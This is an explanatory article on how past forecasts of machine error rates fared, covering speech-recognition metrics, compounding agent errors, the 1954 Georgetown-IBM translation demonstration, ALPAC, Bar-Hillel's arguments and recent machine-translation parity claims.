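# Past forecasts of AI error rates, and how they turned out

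## What an error-rate forecast says and how to check one

An error-rate forecast is a prediction of how often a machine will make mistakes in the future. People have published such forecasts since 1954, first about machine translation, then about speech recognition, print and handwriting recognition, and self-driving cars. The most recent ones concern the language models behind chatbots, which sometimes present false or unsupported statements as fact, an error researchers call hallucination. The forecasters included scientists writing about their own field, people running companies with a product to sell, and technology writers.

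Many of these forecasts have come due, but checking them can be difficult. For example, the remark "computers will soon understand speech as well as we do" has no date or measure, and it might be true of a newsreader in a studio but false of a family at dinner.

### Counting mistakes

In speech recognition the usual measure is word error rate. A person writes down the correct text, the machine produces its own version, and a scoring program finds the smallest number of changes that separates the two. A change can be a substitution (a wrong word), a deletion (a missing word) or an insertion (an extra word). Then:

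word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the correct text

Suppose the speaker said "the ship leaves the harbour at nine tonight" and the machine wrote "the sheep leaves harbour at about nine tonight". The transcript has one substitution (sheep), one deletion (the second "the") and one insertion (about). Three errors over eight spoken words give an error rate of 37.5%.

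Real output can be much worse. *Automatic Speech Recognition*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), gives the example of a telephone call in which "left the portable phone upstairs" came out as "love to portable form of stores". The whole utterance had 13 words and ten errors, an error rate of 76.9%. Because inserted words count as errors, the rate can exceed 100%. A machine that writes five wrong words where the speaker said two has an error rate of 250%.

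Character error rate is the same calculation with characters in place of words, and it suits machines that read text. If a machine reads "harbour" as "harbonr" in the sentence above, it gets one word in eight wrong (12.5%) but only one character in 43, counting spaces (2.3%). *The Fourth Annual Test of OCR Accuracy* (Rice, Jenkins and Nartker, 1995) compared commercial and research page readers this way. It counted the fewest edits a human corrector would need and reported the result as accuracy, the share of characters left after subtracting the errors. Readers of old forecasts have to watch for the difference, since "99% accurate" per character still means about twenty mistakes on a page of 2,000 characters.

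Neither measure captures how much a mistake matters. Missing "Tuesday" counts no more than missing "of". Researchers generally agree that this is a defect but, according to Jurafsky and Martin, have struggled to find a replacement that works for every use. Testers also tidy both texts before scoring, for instance by dropping "um" or spelling out "$100", and more generous tidying can lower the rate even if the machine hasn't changed.

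A claim of human parity, meaning an error rate no higher than that of people doing the same task on the same test, depends on which people are compared. NIST's *ASR Metrics*, a slide from the US standards agency, gives a word error rate of 10.3% for closed captions produced by people. A machine with an 8% error rate would have done better than those captioners, but it might still have made far more errors than a careful transcriber with time to replay the recording.

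### How small rates add up

If a machine gets 99% of words right and its mistakes are independent of one another, nearly one in five of its 20-word sentences will contain an error. In general, if it gets each word right with probability p, the chance that n words in a row are all correct is p^n. For p = 0.99 and n = 20, that is 0.99^20, or about 82%.

The same arithmetic applies to AI agents, language models that carry out a task over many steps. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, give as a baseline that at 99% accuracy per step, the chance of a faultless run drops below one half at 69 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to show that a model with accuracy p per step can finish a task of ln(s)/ln(p) steps with a chance of success s. With s at one half, 99% accuracy allows about 69 steps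 and 99.9% allows about 693. So a gain of less than one percentage point, barely visible on a chart of accuracy, makes the feasible task ten times longer. Forecasters who track accuracy could therefore honestly predict stagnation while those who track task length predict rapid progress.

Assuming that errors are independent is convenient, but real errors mostly aren't. In the page-reading test, Rice and colleagues found that about 50 to 60% of the errors fell on the worst fifth of the pages in most samples, and 70 to 80% in a sample of government technical documents. When errors cluster like this, more sentences are error-free than the formula predicts. Clustering can also make a search more likely to miss a term that appears several times in a document. If a machine misreads one search term in ten, and a document contains the term three times, the chance of missing all three is one in a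 thousand if the errors are independent. But a printing flaw that spoiled one copy of the term may well have spoiled the others.

One mistake can also make a language model more likely to make another. Sinha and colleagues gave models a very easy task, looking up numbers in a list and keeping a running total, and planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more wrong answers they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect. Because the researchers controlled the history, their result is better evidence that errors cause further errors than an observation that failures cluster.

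A recent attempt to describe agents with a single number showed how much the assumption matters. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a person would need for the task. On that model, the tasks an agent completes 99% of the time are about one seventieth as long as those it completes half the time. The philosopher Toby Ord, who had proposed the idea, withdrew it in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton had persuaded him that the risk of failure falls as a task proceeds. This need not contradict the experiment with planted errors, since a pool of easy and hard tasks will show a falling risk even if the risk within each task is constant. A bigger worry for forecasters is that Hamilton's curve and the one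 used by METR, the research organisation whose measurements he reanalysed, fitted those measurements about equally well but differed by a factor of twenty on the length of task an agent could finish 99% of the time. Many practical uses need success rates near 99%, which are much harder to measure than rates near one half.

Developers can also make results reliable in ways other than lowering the error rate for each step. Even at one error per million steps, a system has only a 37% chance of completing a million steps without a mistake if nothing catches errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that breaks the work into the smallest possible pieces and uses many agents, each handling one step at a time. A forecast about a model can therefore prove right while one about a product built around it proves wrong, or the reverse.

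### Four kinds of forecast

Almost every prediction about machine error fits one of four forms. The examples here are invented.

| Kind | Example | Evidence that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | "The word error rate on telephone calls will halve every three years." | Repeated measurements on the same test |
| Threshold | "By 2030 software will transcribe telephone calls as accurately as a professional." | People and machine on the same calls, at the date |
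| Elimination | "In five years dictation software will no longer make mistakes." | On a strict reading, one mistake after the deadline |
| Impossibility | "Software of this type will never get below 10% on dinner-table conversation." | One result below 10% |

Simple arithmetic can turn a trend forecast into a threshold forecast, but not into an elimination forecast, because an error rate that keeps halving never reaches zero. An error rate of 20% that halves every three years takes about 23 years to reach one in a thousand, and a busy system still makes many mistakes at that rate. People who call a problem "solved" usually mean that the residual error, the mistakes that remain once a system is good enough to use, no longer bothers them. That is a reasonable use of the word, but they are making a threshold claim without specifying the threshold.

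Anyone can refute a forecast that a machine is impossible by building it, but no amount of waiting can confirm a "never" that has no end date. The fairest way to check such a forecast is to ask whether it has held so far.

### Steady decline and the floor

The best-known rule about how error rates behave is that they "decline by a fixed percentage each year, to an asymptote" whose height depends on the task and the quality of the data. It comes from the linguist Mark Liberman and is quoted in *50 Years of Data Science*, by the statistician David Donoho. Liberman was summarising experience with a research method in which a funder sets a task, every team gets the same data, and a referee scores the results on test material the teams have not seen. The American defence research agency DARPA adopted this method for machine translation in the late 1980s, with NIST as referee, and later used it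 for fingerprints, printed text and much else. Liberman added that progress usually comes from many small improvements, and that a change of 1% can be a reason to celebrate.

An asymptote is a level that a curve approaches without crossing. For an error rate it is the error floor, the level below which the rate stops falling on a given task and test. One way to write the rule down is:

e(t) = f + (e0 − f) × 2^(−t/h)

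Here e(t) is the error rate after t years, e0 is the rate at the start, f is the floor and h is the halving time, which is how long the part of the error rate above the floor takes to fall by half. With no floor, h is the time the whole error rate takes to halve.

Suppose a system's error rate starts at 20%, with a halving time of three years. After ten years, the factor 2^(−10/3) is about 0.099. With no floor, the error rate is then 20% × 0.099, or about 2%. With a floor of 4%, only the 16 points above it shrink, so the error rate is 4% + 16% × 0.099, or about 5.6%.

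| Years from start | No floor | Floor of 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10% | 12% |
| 6 | 5% | 8% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 5.6% |
| 15 | 0.6% | 4.5% |

After one year the two systems have error rates of 15.9% and 16.7%, and a change of test material could easily shift the results by more than that gap. Yet the system without a floor reaches 5% in six years and 3% in about eight, while the system with a floor takes twelve years to reach 5% and never reaches 3%. Suppose a forecaster sees only the first three years of the system with a floor, when its error rate falls from 20% to 12%, and fits a steady decline with no floor. The forecast for year ten will be 3.6%, when the true figure is 5.6%, and nothing in the early data would have exposed the mistake. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* describes a similar difficulty with measurements of how long a task AI agents can finish.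 The existing data do not distinguish a curve that levels off from curves that eventually pass any threshold.

Part of a floor can come from the test. If two words in every hundred of the "correct" text are wrong, a perfect machine will have an error rate of about 2%. Some recordings also contain words that nobody can make out. Another part of the floor may come from the method, and a better method or more data will lower that part. A floor that held for a decade is therefore weak evidence for a forecast that lower error rates are impossible.

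Liberman's rule deserves some weight because it summarises decades of refereed tests in several fields. But it is a generalisation from experience, and the percentage may change when the methods do. The rule also comes from fields with a shared, stable test, which Donoho thinks are essentially the fields where machine learning has succeeded. It may not hold for errors on open roads or in open-ended conversation.

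### Scoring a forecast

Each case needs five facts: the claim as its author worded it, the date, the measure, the conditions and the later result. For self-driving cars, the measure is often the rate of disengagements, which are moments in testing when the car leaves autonomous mode because of a failure or for safety. For language models, it may be the share of answers that contain a hallucination, which depends on how the test treats abstentions, cases where the model gives no answer because it lacks the information.

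Whether an error-rate forecast comes true often depends on the conditions in which errors are measured. Suppose an executive had said in 2018 that within five years software would transcribe spoken English with fewer than five errors per hundred words, without specifying the kind of speech. Jurafsky and Martin list word error rates from roughly the best systems of 2023 and 2024. The forecast holds easily for clearly recorded audiobooks, at 1.4%, and narrowly fails for telephone conversations between strangers, at 5.8%. It fails by more for business meetings (11%), interviews with speakers of African American English (16.2%), and dinner parties recorded with distant microphones (25.5%).

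The verdicts are these:

- **Met.** The stated level arrived by the stated date, or the trend held, on the measure and under the conditions that a listener at the time would have understood. An open-ended "never" counts as met for as long as it holds.
- **Met only on narrow terms.** The level arrived, but on an easier test, in a smaller domain or by a looser measure than the wording promised. The imaginary executive belongs here.
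- **Late.** The level arrived after the date.
- **Not met.** The date passed and the level had still not arrived by December 2026, the trend clearly broke, or somebody achieved what the forecaster had ruled out.
- **Too vague to judge.** The claim lacks a measure, a date or a condition, and no fair reading supplies it.

A forecast whose date is still ahead gets no verdict, unless events have already settled it.

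A forecast that misses is too optimistic if it predicted fewer errors than occurred or faster improvement, and too pessimistic if it predicted more errors or slower improvement. A forecast that errors will fall below a threshold or disappear by 2030 is still correct if that happens in 2024, so it can only miss by being too optimistic. A forecast that something is impossible can only be refuted by someone achieving it, so its misses are always too pessimistic. Only a trend forecast can miss in either direction. The misses in a collection made up mostly of forecasts with deadlines will therefore lean towards optimism, whatever the forecasters' temperament, and people's habit of remembering famous failures adds to that lean.

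## Machine translation, 1954 to 1966: "five, perhaps three years"

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer in New York that translated Russian sentences into English. Léon Dostert, the Georgetown language scholar behind the project, had set up the simultaneous interpretation at the Nuremberg trials. He told the audience that machines might do practical translation in "five, perhaps three years", which became the best-known forecast of the period. Twelve years later, a committee advising the US government found that no machine could yet translate ordinary scientific text unaided.

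### Six rules and 250 dictionary entries

The machine's dictionary had 250 entries, each a whole Russian word, a stem or an ending, with at most two English equivalents. The entries carried numerical codes, and six rules determined how the machine handled them. *701 Translator* (1954), IBM's press release for the event, illustrates a change in word order with *gyeneral mayor*, which becomes "major general" in English. The entry for *mayor* carried the code 110, which made the machine search backwards for a code 21. It found one on *gyeneral* and printed the two words in reverse order.

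Another rule chose between meanings. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, by the historian Hutchins (2004), gives the example of the stem *ugl-*, which the dictionary translated as either "coal" or "angle". The stem's code, 121, made the machine check the code of the ending that followed. The machine chose "coal" if that code was 221, as in *uglya*, and "angle" if it was 222, as in *ugla*. The ending then triggered a separate rule that put "of" before the noun.

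The machine translated just over sixty sentences. Most were about organic chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes". About twenty were on general subjects, such as "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning", and the newspapers preferred those. According to Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, the program could have translated more chemistry sentences of the same shape with a bigger dictionary, but the general sentences relied on entries and codes that the team had written specifically for them. The sample had no negatives, questions or subordinate clauses.

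### The forecast and its retellings

Dostert predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence", machine translation "in important functional areas of several languages may well be an accomplished fact".

That puts the date between January 1957 and January 1959. The "functional areas" were most likely technical fields, because Dostert expected to begin with a separate dictionary for each field and to reach everyday language later. His forecast covered "several languages", not just Russian and English. He called the outcome likely but not certain ("may well be"), and gave no error rate that would count as "an accomplished fact". He described the demonstration as "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the place where the Wright brothers first flew, and warned that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English book out at the other.

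Reporters quoted Dostert accurately but surrounded the quotation with bolder claims. *The Georgetown-IBM demonstration, 7th January 1954* (Hutchins, 1994) reprints two of the newspaper stories. According to the *Christian Science Monitor*, IBM and Georgetown expected machines to be translating "all languages with equal aplomb and dispatch" within a few years. The project's own members encouraged some of this. Cuthbert Hurd of IBM told the *New York Times* that a special translating machine should be ready in three to five years, by which time the Georgetown scholars believed they could finish the linguistic side. Ubell (1954) reported in the *New York Herald Tribune* that Dostert also expected machines that could read printed Russian without punched cards in three to five years.

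Ubell also wrote that the machine would eventually choose the right meanings of "taxi" and "apron" in a sentence about a woman who taxied her plane and then went home to do housework. In 2004 Hutchins listed this among Dostert's predictions, though he doubted that the words were Dostert's. In the longer history he concluded that Ubell had probably made the prediction himself, since no other newspaper carried it.

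Later retellings dropped the qualifications altogether. According to the website History of Information, some of the participants claimed that machine translation would be "a solved problem" within three to five years. Hurd's remark comes fairly close to that, but Dostert's does not. Dostert made a threshold forecast without stating the threshold, and the retelling turned it into an elimination forecast.

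### What sixty sentences could show

Even if the machine had correctly translated sixty sentences drawn at random from Russian chemistry journals, that result would have been compatible with an error in about one sentence out of twenty. If a machine gets a share p of all sentences wrong, its chance of translating sixty in a row correctly is (1 − p)^60, which falls to 5% when p is about 4.9%.

The actual test was not fair in this sense, because the team chose the sentences and wrote the dictionary and rules to suit them. A perfect score showed that the program worked as designed, but gave almost no information about its error rate on sentences the team had not seen.

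A small sample also understates how hard it is to translate open text. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whom MIT had appointed in 1951 as the first researcher in the field, pointed out in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960) that a twenty-word Russian sentence may have tens of thousands of possible English renderings, because so many of its words have more than one equivalent. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves four with three options each, 3^4 = 81 renderings remain, and the reader needs one. Bar-Hillel thought that existing methods would leave five or six words unsettled rather than four. He borrowed the name "80% fallacy" for the belief that the last fifth of the problem would take a fifth of the work. He expected it to take many times as much effort as the rest, with a few percent out of reach.

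Russian has no articles, so a translator into English has to decide when to write "the". *Brief History of Machine Translation Research* (Dostert, 1957) reports that Georgetown's rules for this choice were about 80% accurate on the text tested. If a sentence requires five such choices and the errors are independent, the chance of getting them all right is 0.8^5, or about 33%.

### The outcome by 1966

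Dostert gave that paper in 1957, at the early end of his forecast. By then he had more than twenty researchers and a government grant, and he described the field as "still barely past the threshold of our investigation". The later date, January 1959, also passed without the forecast coming true. In 1962, after eight years of work, the Georgetown project tried to produce translations that people could use. It had to hire people to correct the output, a step called post-editing, and the corrected translations took slightly longer to produce and cost more than ordinary human ones.

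That account comes from *Language and Machines* (1966), the report of ALPAC, a committee the National Academy of Sciences had set up to advise the agencies funding the research. ALPAC defined machine translation as going from machine-readable text to useful text with no human translator or editor. It concluded that, by this definition, there had been no machine translation of general scientific text "and none is in immediate prospect". At least one member, Oettinger, had already made up his mind on part of the question. Oettinger (1963) agreed with the main outlines of Bar-Hillel's criticism and blamed "over-zealous propagandists" for the field's expectations.

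But ALPAC also had measurements from the American Institutes for Research, which had tested people on Russian documents in three versions: a human translation, raw machine output and post-edited machine output. The table shows how much worse readers did with the machine versions than with the human one.

| Subject and version | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw output | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
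| Physics, post-edited | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw output | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, post-edited | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

These figures measure how the errors affected readers, which may make them more useful here than error rates. Raw output was usable to some extent. The more damaging result for the programme was that post-editing restored most of the lost accuracy but, in the earth sciences, hardly any of the lost comprehension.

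Machine translation did not save time either. The US Air Force's translation service, which post-edited its machine output, took 109 days to deliver an average document. Outside contractors usually took 65 days plus 1.3 days per thousand words, so they would have been faster for anything shorter than about 34,000 words. Most of the Air Force's delay came from editing, production and queues between the stages, so a faster computer would not have shortened it much.

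Human translation was also cheap and plentiful. The government paid between $9 and $66 per thousand words, depending on the method. About 500 translators were looking for work through the US Employment Service, whose Washington office had no requests for a full-time translator. ALPAC's advice to cut spending on practical machine translation was therefore based on the labour market as well as the quality of the output.

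ALPAC printed samples from four programs that had translated the same Russian article on space biology. One translated guinea pigs as "the maritime piglets". Another turned the cells of different tissues into "cages of different fabrics". A third often printed every candidate translation and left the choice to the reader, as in "experiments on/in/at/to mammals". ALPAC compared these samples with some sentences from the 1954 system and observed that the older sentences were easier to read. Hutchins objects that a demonstration built around a few sentences cannot be compared with systems meant for real articles. He is right that the comparison doesn't measure progress, but it does illustrate how misleading the demonstration had been about how well systems would handle unrestricted text.

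Even the 1954 partners had lost confidence. Paul Garvin, the linguist who had worked out the rules with Dostert, had moved to Bunker-Ramo and told ALPAC that he would not advise the company to start a translation service. J. C. R. Licklider of IBM said the same about his company.

Dostert's forecast, as he worded it, came true late. His hedge, "may well be", makes the miss more excusable, but machine translation was not an "accomplished fact" by 1959, if that means people could use it in several technical fields without an editor. That happened later, first in very narrow fields such as weather reports and then much more widely. The retold version, in which translation would be a solved problem by 1959, was also wrong. On a strict reading, translation is still not solved, since the systems continue to make mistakes.

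ALPAC correctly forecast that there was no immediate prospect of machine translation of general scientific text. The forecast may have helped make itself true, because the report virtually ended large-scale American funding. The MIT researcher Victor Yngve told the committee he was convinced that fully automatic translation would some day be feasible and economical, but that it was "anybody's guess how soon". He was right, but he gave no date, so his forecast could never have been proved wrong.

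### A date from a panel of experts

While ALPAC was beginning its work, the RAND Corporation published *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964), an early attempt to forecast technology by polling experts systematically. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a series of questionnaires separately and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. This is meant to avoid the effects of a face-to-face meeting, such as reluctance to abandon an opinion stated in public. Eighty-two people took part, in six panels.

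For each development, the experts gave the year by which they thought it had an even chance of happening. The science panel's median for "Automated language translators" was 1975 or earlier. The published list is in order of median date, and translators come fourth, two places ahead of reliable weather forecasts, whose median was 1975. A separate panel on automation considered an "Automatic language translator" with "correct grammar" and ranked it tenth of 25 developments.

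The science panel's forecast is too vague to judge. The Air Force was already operating a machine officially named the Automatic Language Translator, with human editors correcting its output, so on a loose reading the event had happened before the panel was asked. If the panel meant useful translation of general text without an editor, its date was much too early. Gordon and Helmer cautioned that each participant was an expert on some of the subjects but not necessarily all. Sharing opinions between rounds could bring the participants closer together, but they still lacked the measurements of translation quality that ALPAC published two years later.

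### Bar-Hillel's box in the pen

Bar-Hillel's 1960 paper was an argument that full automation at human quality would remain out of reach however hard people worked on it. By high quality he meant the standard of a qualified human translator. His example was a short story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play, and many languages have different words for the two. The argument has five steps:

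1. In this story the word has one correct meaning, the playpen, and any competent reader sees it at once.
2. The reader relies on knowledge of the world. Toy boxes are bigger than writing pens and smaller than playpens. Neither the grammar nor a dictionary contains this.
3. A computer does not have this knowledge. Giving it enough for all such cases would mean supplying a "universal encyclopedia", an idea Bar-Hillel called "utterly chimerical".
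4. Storing facts would not be enough anyway, because people infer new ones without limit. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five and fewer than nine. Nobody had seriously proposed how to make a machine draw such inferences as people do.
5. Sentences like this do occur in real texts, so any service that promises human quality will need a human editor.

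Bar-Hillel admitted he had no idea how often they occurred, and he was ready to believe that a whole scientific article might not contain one. He therefore claimed only that the error floor was above a good translator's, without putting a figure on it.

The first two steps have held up well. They also answered the mathematician Warren Weaver's 1949 suggestion that enough neighbouring words would settle the meaning of any ambiguous one. Bar-Hillel replied that this was true only for a reader who already understood the world. The third step failed. He imagined that people would have to supply the encyclopedia, but language models acquire much of this knowledge by training on enormous quantities of text. The fourth was a fair description of research in 1960, but he was wrong to conclude from the absence of any serious proposal that "no existing or imaginable program" could choose the right meaning.

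Bar-Hillel's sentence is now a poor test because so many textbooks discuss it that a language model's training data probably includes both the sentence and the answer. A better test is the Winograd Schema Challenge, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2011. One of its questions is what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". The answer again depends on relative size, and a translator into French has to work it out because the French word for trophy is masculine and the word for suitcase is feminine. By 2019, several language models trained on problems of this kind were getting more than 90% of them right. This is far beyond what Bar-Hillel thought a program could do, though it doesn't prove that programs can translate flawlessly.

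In 1960 Bar-Hillel said that fully automatic high-quality translation would not come "in the foreseeable future", which was correct if he meant the next few decades. Two years later he went further, writing that the quality of unaided machine translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific and technical material (Bar-Hillel 1962). The later forecast was wrong, since machine translations of technical prose now often come close to professional work.

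Bar-Hillel was too optimistic about the alternative he favoured, which was high-quality commercial translation done partly by machine. The main text of *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) described this in a section heading as "Attainable in the Near Future". Two years later, Georgetown's combination of machine and editor was slower and more expensive than a translator working alone.

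## Machine translation since 2015: forecasts of human quality

In 1966, ALPAC judged machine translation by how well people understood the results. By 2015, anyone with a phone could get a readable translation for free, and forecasters were predicting when machines would match human translators. Xuedong Huang of Microsoft expected them to do so for speech by 2020. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted 2029, and Translated, a translation company in Rome, extrapolated a trend to about 2028. Machine translations are now better than commissioned human translations for some language pairs and worse for others, and the result sometimes depends on how testers measure errors.

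### Measuring translation errors

Word error rate suits speech recognition because a recording has one correct transcript, but a sentence has many correct translations. BLEU, the best-known automatic measure, which IBM researchers introduced in 2002, only partly deals with this. It calculates what share of the machine's single words, and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences, also appears in a human reference translation. The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, reduced if the output is too short.

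Scoring translations by their overlap with a reference translation can rank a wrong translation above a right one. If the reference is "the committee rejected the plan", the translation "the committee turned down the proposal" has the right meaning, but only three of its six words and one of its five pairs of adjacent words match. "The committee accepted the plan" has the wrong meaning, but four of its five words and two of its four pairs match.

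Newer metrics are neural networks trained to imitate human ratings, and some don't need a reference translation. They can handle paraphrase but can also miss obvious errors. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) used metrics of this kind to choose the best of up to 26 machine translations of each document. For 51 of the 198 documents that should have been translated into Kazakh, the chosen translation was in Russian.

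Developers can also train a system to score well on a metric. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has compared systems every year since 2006. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report that a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair but one. Human raters gave its translations from English into Egyptian Arabic 3.2 points out of 100. Its developers had trained it with metrics much like those used in the ranking. Many systems also wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, which automatic metrics would probably miss.

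Human ratings avoid these failures. For years, raters usually saw one sentence at a time and scored it from 0 to 100. Under a stricter method, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark each error and label its type and severity. A formula then converts the marks into a score, commonly by subtracting one point for each minor error and five for each major one. WMT now mostly uses a cheaper hybrid called Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which raters mark minor and major errors and then choose a score out of 100 themselves.

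Raters often disagree about individual passages. In 2025 the correlation between WMT raters who scored the same translations was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic but only 0.23 for Chinese. The company Translated based its forecast on a more practical measure, the time a professional needs to correct a machine's draft.

### Huang's 2020 and Kurzweil's 2029

In December 2014, Microsoft launched Skype Translator, which translated voice calls. The next year Huang, the company's chief speech scientist, gave a talk at Purdue University. *Progress & Prospects in Speech Technology*, a timeline kept by the veteran speech researcher Moore, records Huang's prediction for 2020 as "we can translate your voice as good as a human".

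Moore's entry records one sentence second-hand, and Huang may have attached conditions that it leaves out. As recorded, this is a threshold forecast with a clear date and a human standard, but it doesn't specify the languages, the kind of speech or the measure. Given what Microsoft was selling, listeners probably thought of conversation between speakers of major languages. Translating conversation is harder than translating text because the machine must first recognise the words, and any recognition errors carry over into the translation.

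According to HuffPost's *Ray Kurzweil on Translation Technology*, Kurzweil expected machines to "reach human levels of translation quality by the year 2029". He had a reservation about literature, which he thought even the best human translators could not fully carry over into another language. He expected human translators to stay in work, with better tools.

Kurzweil had earlier predicted, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), that spoken-language translation would be common by 2019. Asked about this prediction in the same interview, he replied that "it all depends on the level of quality you're looking for". The prediction was about how many people would use the technology, so it can't be scored as a forecast of errors.

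### The 2018 claim of parity

Two years before Huang's deadline, a Microsoft team announced what it described as the first system to translate sentences of news from Chinese into English with the quality and accuracy of a person (Microsoft 2018). The test set was newstest2017, which consists of news stories from the previous year's WMT. Outside bilingual raters compared the system's output with two independent human translations. Huang, who by then oversaw the company's speech, language and translation work, called the result a major milestone.

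The raters scored sentences one at a time, and the team counted parity as reached if the machine and human scores did not differ significantly. The lack of a significant difference can mean that no difference exists or that the test is not sensitive enough to detect it. Within months, two groups of researchers argued that the second explanation applied here.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators to choose between a machine translation and a human one. When the translators saw isolated sentences, they had no significant preference on accuracy of meaning, but they found the human English more fluent. When they saw whole documents, they preferred the human version for both accuracy and fluency. Raters who see one sentence at a time can't notice when a translation changes a company's name from one sentence to the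 next or refers to a woman as "he".

Toral, Castilho, Hu and Way (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found that about half of the Chinese test text was English news that human translators had put into Chinese for the test. Translated text tends to be plainer and closer to the structure of the original language, a quality called translationese, which made it easier for the machine to translate back into English. On the articles first written in Chinese, the human translations were better than the machine's. Professional translators agreed with one another more than non-experts did and distinguished human from machine translations more clearly. The human translations also contained mistakes, which had made them easier for the machine to match.

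The system was probably as good as those particular translations, sentence by sentence, on that mixture of text. But readers of the announcement would have understood it to claim more, so the claim was met only in this narrow sense.

WMT has since adopted most of the critics' advice. Its 2025 organisers used only texts originally written in the source language, showed raters each passage in the context of its document, and hired professional translators or other experienced bilingual raters for most languages. They still found machines ahead of human translators in many cases, so the problems critics raised with the 2018 test don't explain the later results.

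### Translated's line, 2022

Translated's *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* accompanied a keynote by the company's chief executive, Marco Trombetti, at a translation conference in 2022. The company had recorded how long professionals took to correct machine translations in Matecat, its editing program. Time to edit is the seconds a translator spends on a passage divided by the number of words in it. The records covered more than two billion edits by 136,000 freelancers, whom the company described as its best performers.

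Translated defined human quality as one second per word, roughly the time a top professional spends checking a colleague's translation that needs no changes. The Next Web (2023) reported that checking and correcting machine translation took an average of about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 and 2 seconds in January 2023, and was expected to take 1 second in around five years. MultiLingual's *Research from Translated projects that MT is nearing human-like levels of performance* gave a forecast of about six years from 2022, which also implies a date of about 2028.

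The company found the decline "surprisingly linear". A drop of 1.5 seconds in eight years is about 0.19 seconds a year, so a straight line from the two published figures is:

time to edit = 3.5 − 0.19 × (year − 2015)

The line gives almost exactly one second in 2028 and zero in about 2033, when translators would be checking text without spending any time reading it. The line must therefore bend at some point, and the forecast depends on it staying straight until it reaches the target.

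If editing time instead follows Liberman's rule with a floor of one second, the average would be about 1.6 seconds in 2028 and would not reach 1.1 until about 2043. This is because the part above the floor fell from 2.5 seconds to 1 second in eight years, a halving time of about six years. In 2019, halfway through the record, this curve and the straight line differ by less than 0.2 seconds. Translated explained the straight line by saying that each further gain takes exponentially more computing power and data, and that the industry had kept supplying them. If so, the forecast depends partly on future spending.

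The company also included only work into six languages with plenty of training material: English, French, German, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. It excluded sentences that took more than ten seconds per word, and jobs for large customers, where customised systems did far better than average. Most importantly, it dropped every sentence that the translator had not edited.

Leaving out unedited sentences hides some of the improvement. Suppose half of all sentences need no correction and take one second per word to check, while the other half take 2.5 seconds per word. The average is 1.75 seconds, but the published figure would be 2.5. As machines improve, more of their best work is excluded. The exclusion also makes the target oddly strict, because translators would have to find and fix a mistake as quickly as they normally read a sentence without one. In this respect, the forecast may be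 too pessimistic about machine translation.

Translated also reported error counts, which are easier to interpret. Its machine output in 2022 contained about 50 errors per thousand words. Review by a good translator reduced that to about ten, and a second review reduced it to five. When the company described its systems as approaching the singularity, their drafts still had about five times as many errors as a translation that one professional had checked. Translated sells machine translation, and the word "singularity" brought its data more attention than a chart of editing times normally gets.

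### Machines against human translators, 2022 to 2026

WMT's raters often score a human translation alongside machine translations without being told which is which. These scores are the best available record of how the two compare. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, reviewed the competitions in which professionals had marked errors under MQM. A human translation came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. That year, the two human translations into German ranked sixth and ninth of 19 entries, the one into Spanish eighth of 15, and the one from Japanese into Chinese second of 15.

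The exception in the earlier years was Chinese into English, the language pair in Microsoft's announcement. In 2023 the human translation ranked twelfth of 16, but raters found at least one error in 87% of the human translator's passages, so the ranking may reflect a poor reference translation more than excellent machine translation.

By 2024 the test had also become too easy. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty*, a 2025 paper on choosing harder test texts, found that the best system in each language nearly always scored between 90 and 100, and that the top systems translating into Spanish made hardly any errors. When most scores are close to the maximum, raters can't distinguish a very good translation from a merely correct one.

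The organisers responded in 2025 by using a program that predicts, from the source text alone, how badly machines will translate it. For news, social media and speech, they kept the documents that the program predicted machines would translate worst. This put the machines at some disadvantage, because a text that software translates badly may be clear to a person. Even so, human translations reached the top group in only six of the 15 language pairs that included a human translation. The table gives average ESA scores for ten pairs. Different raters scored different rows, so scores are not comparable between rows.

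| Languages | Human translation | Best machine |
|---|---|---|
| English into Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English into Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| English into Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English into Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 |
| English into Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 |
| English into Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 |
| English into Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 |
| English into Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| Czech into German | 82.8 | 90.7 |
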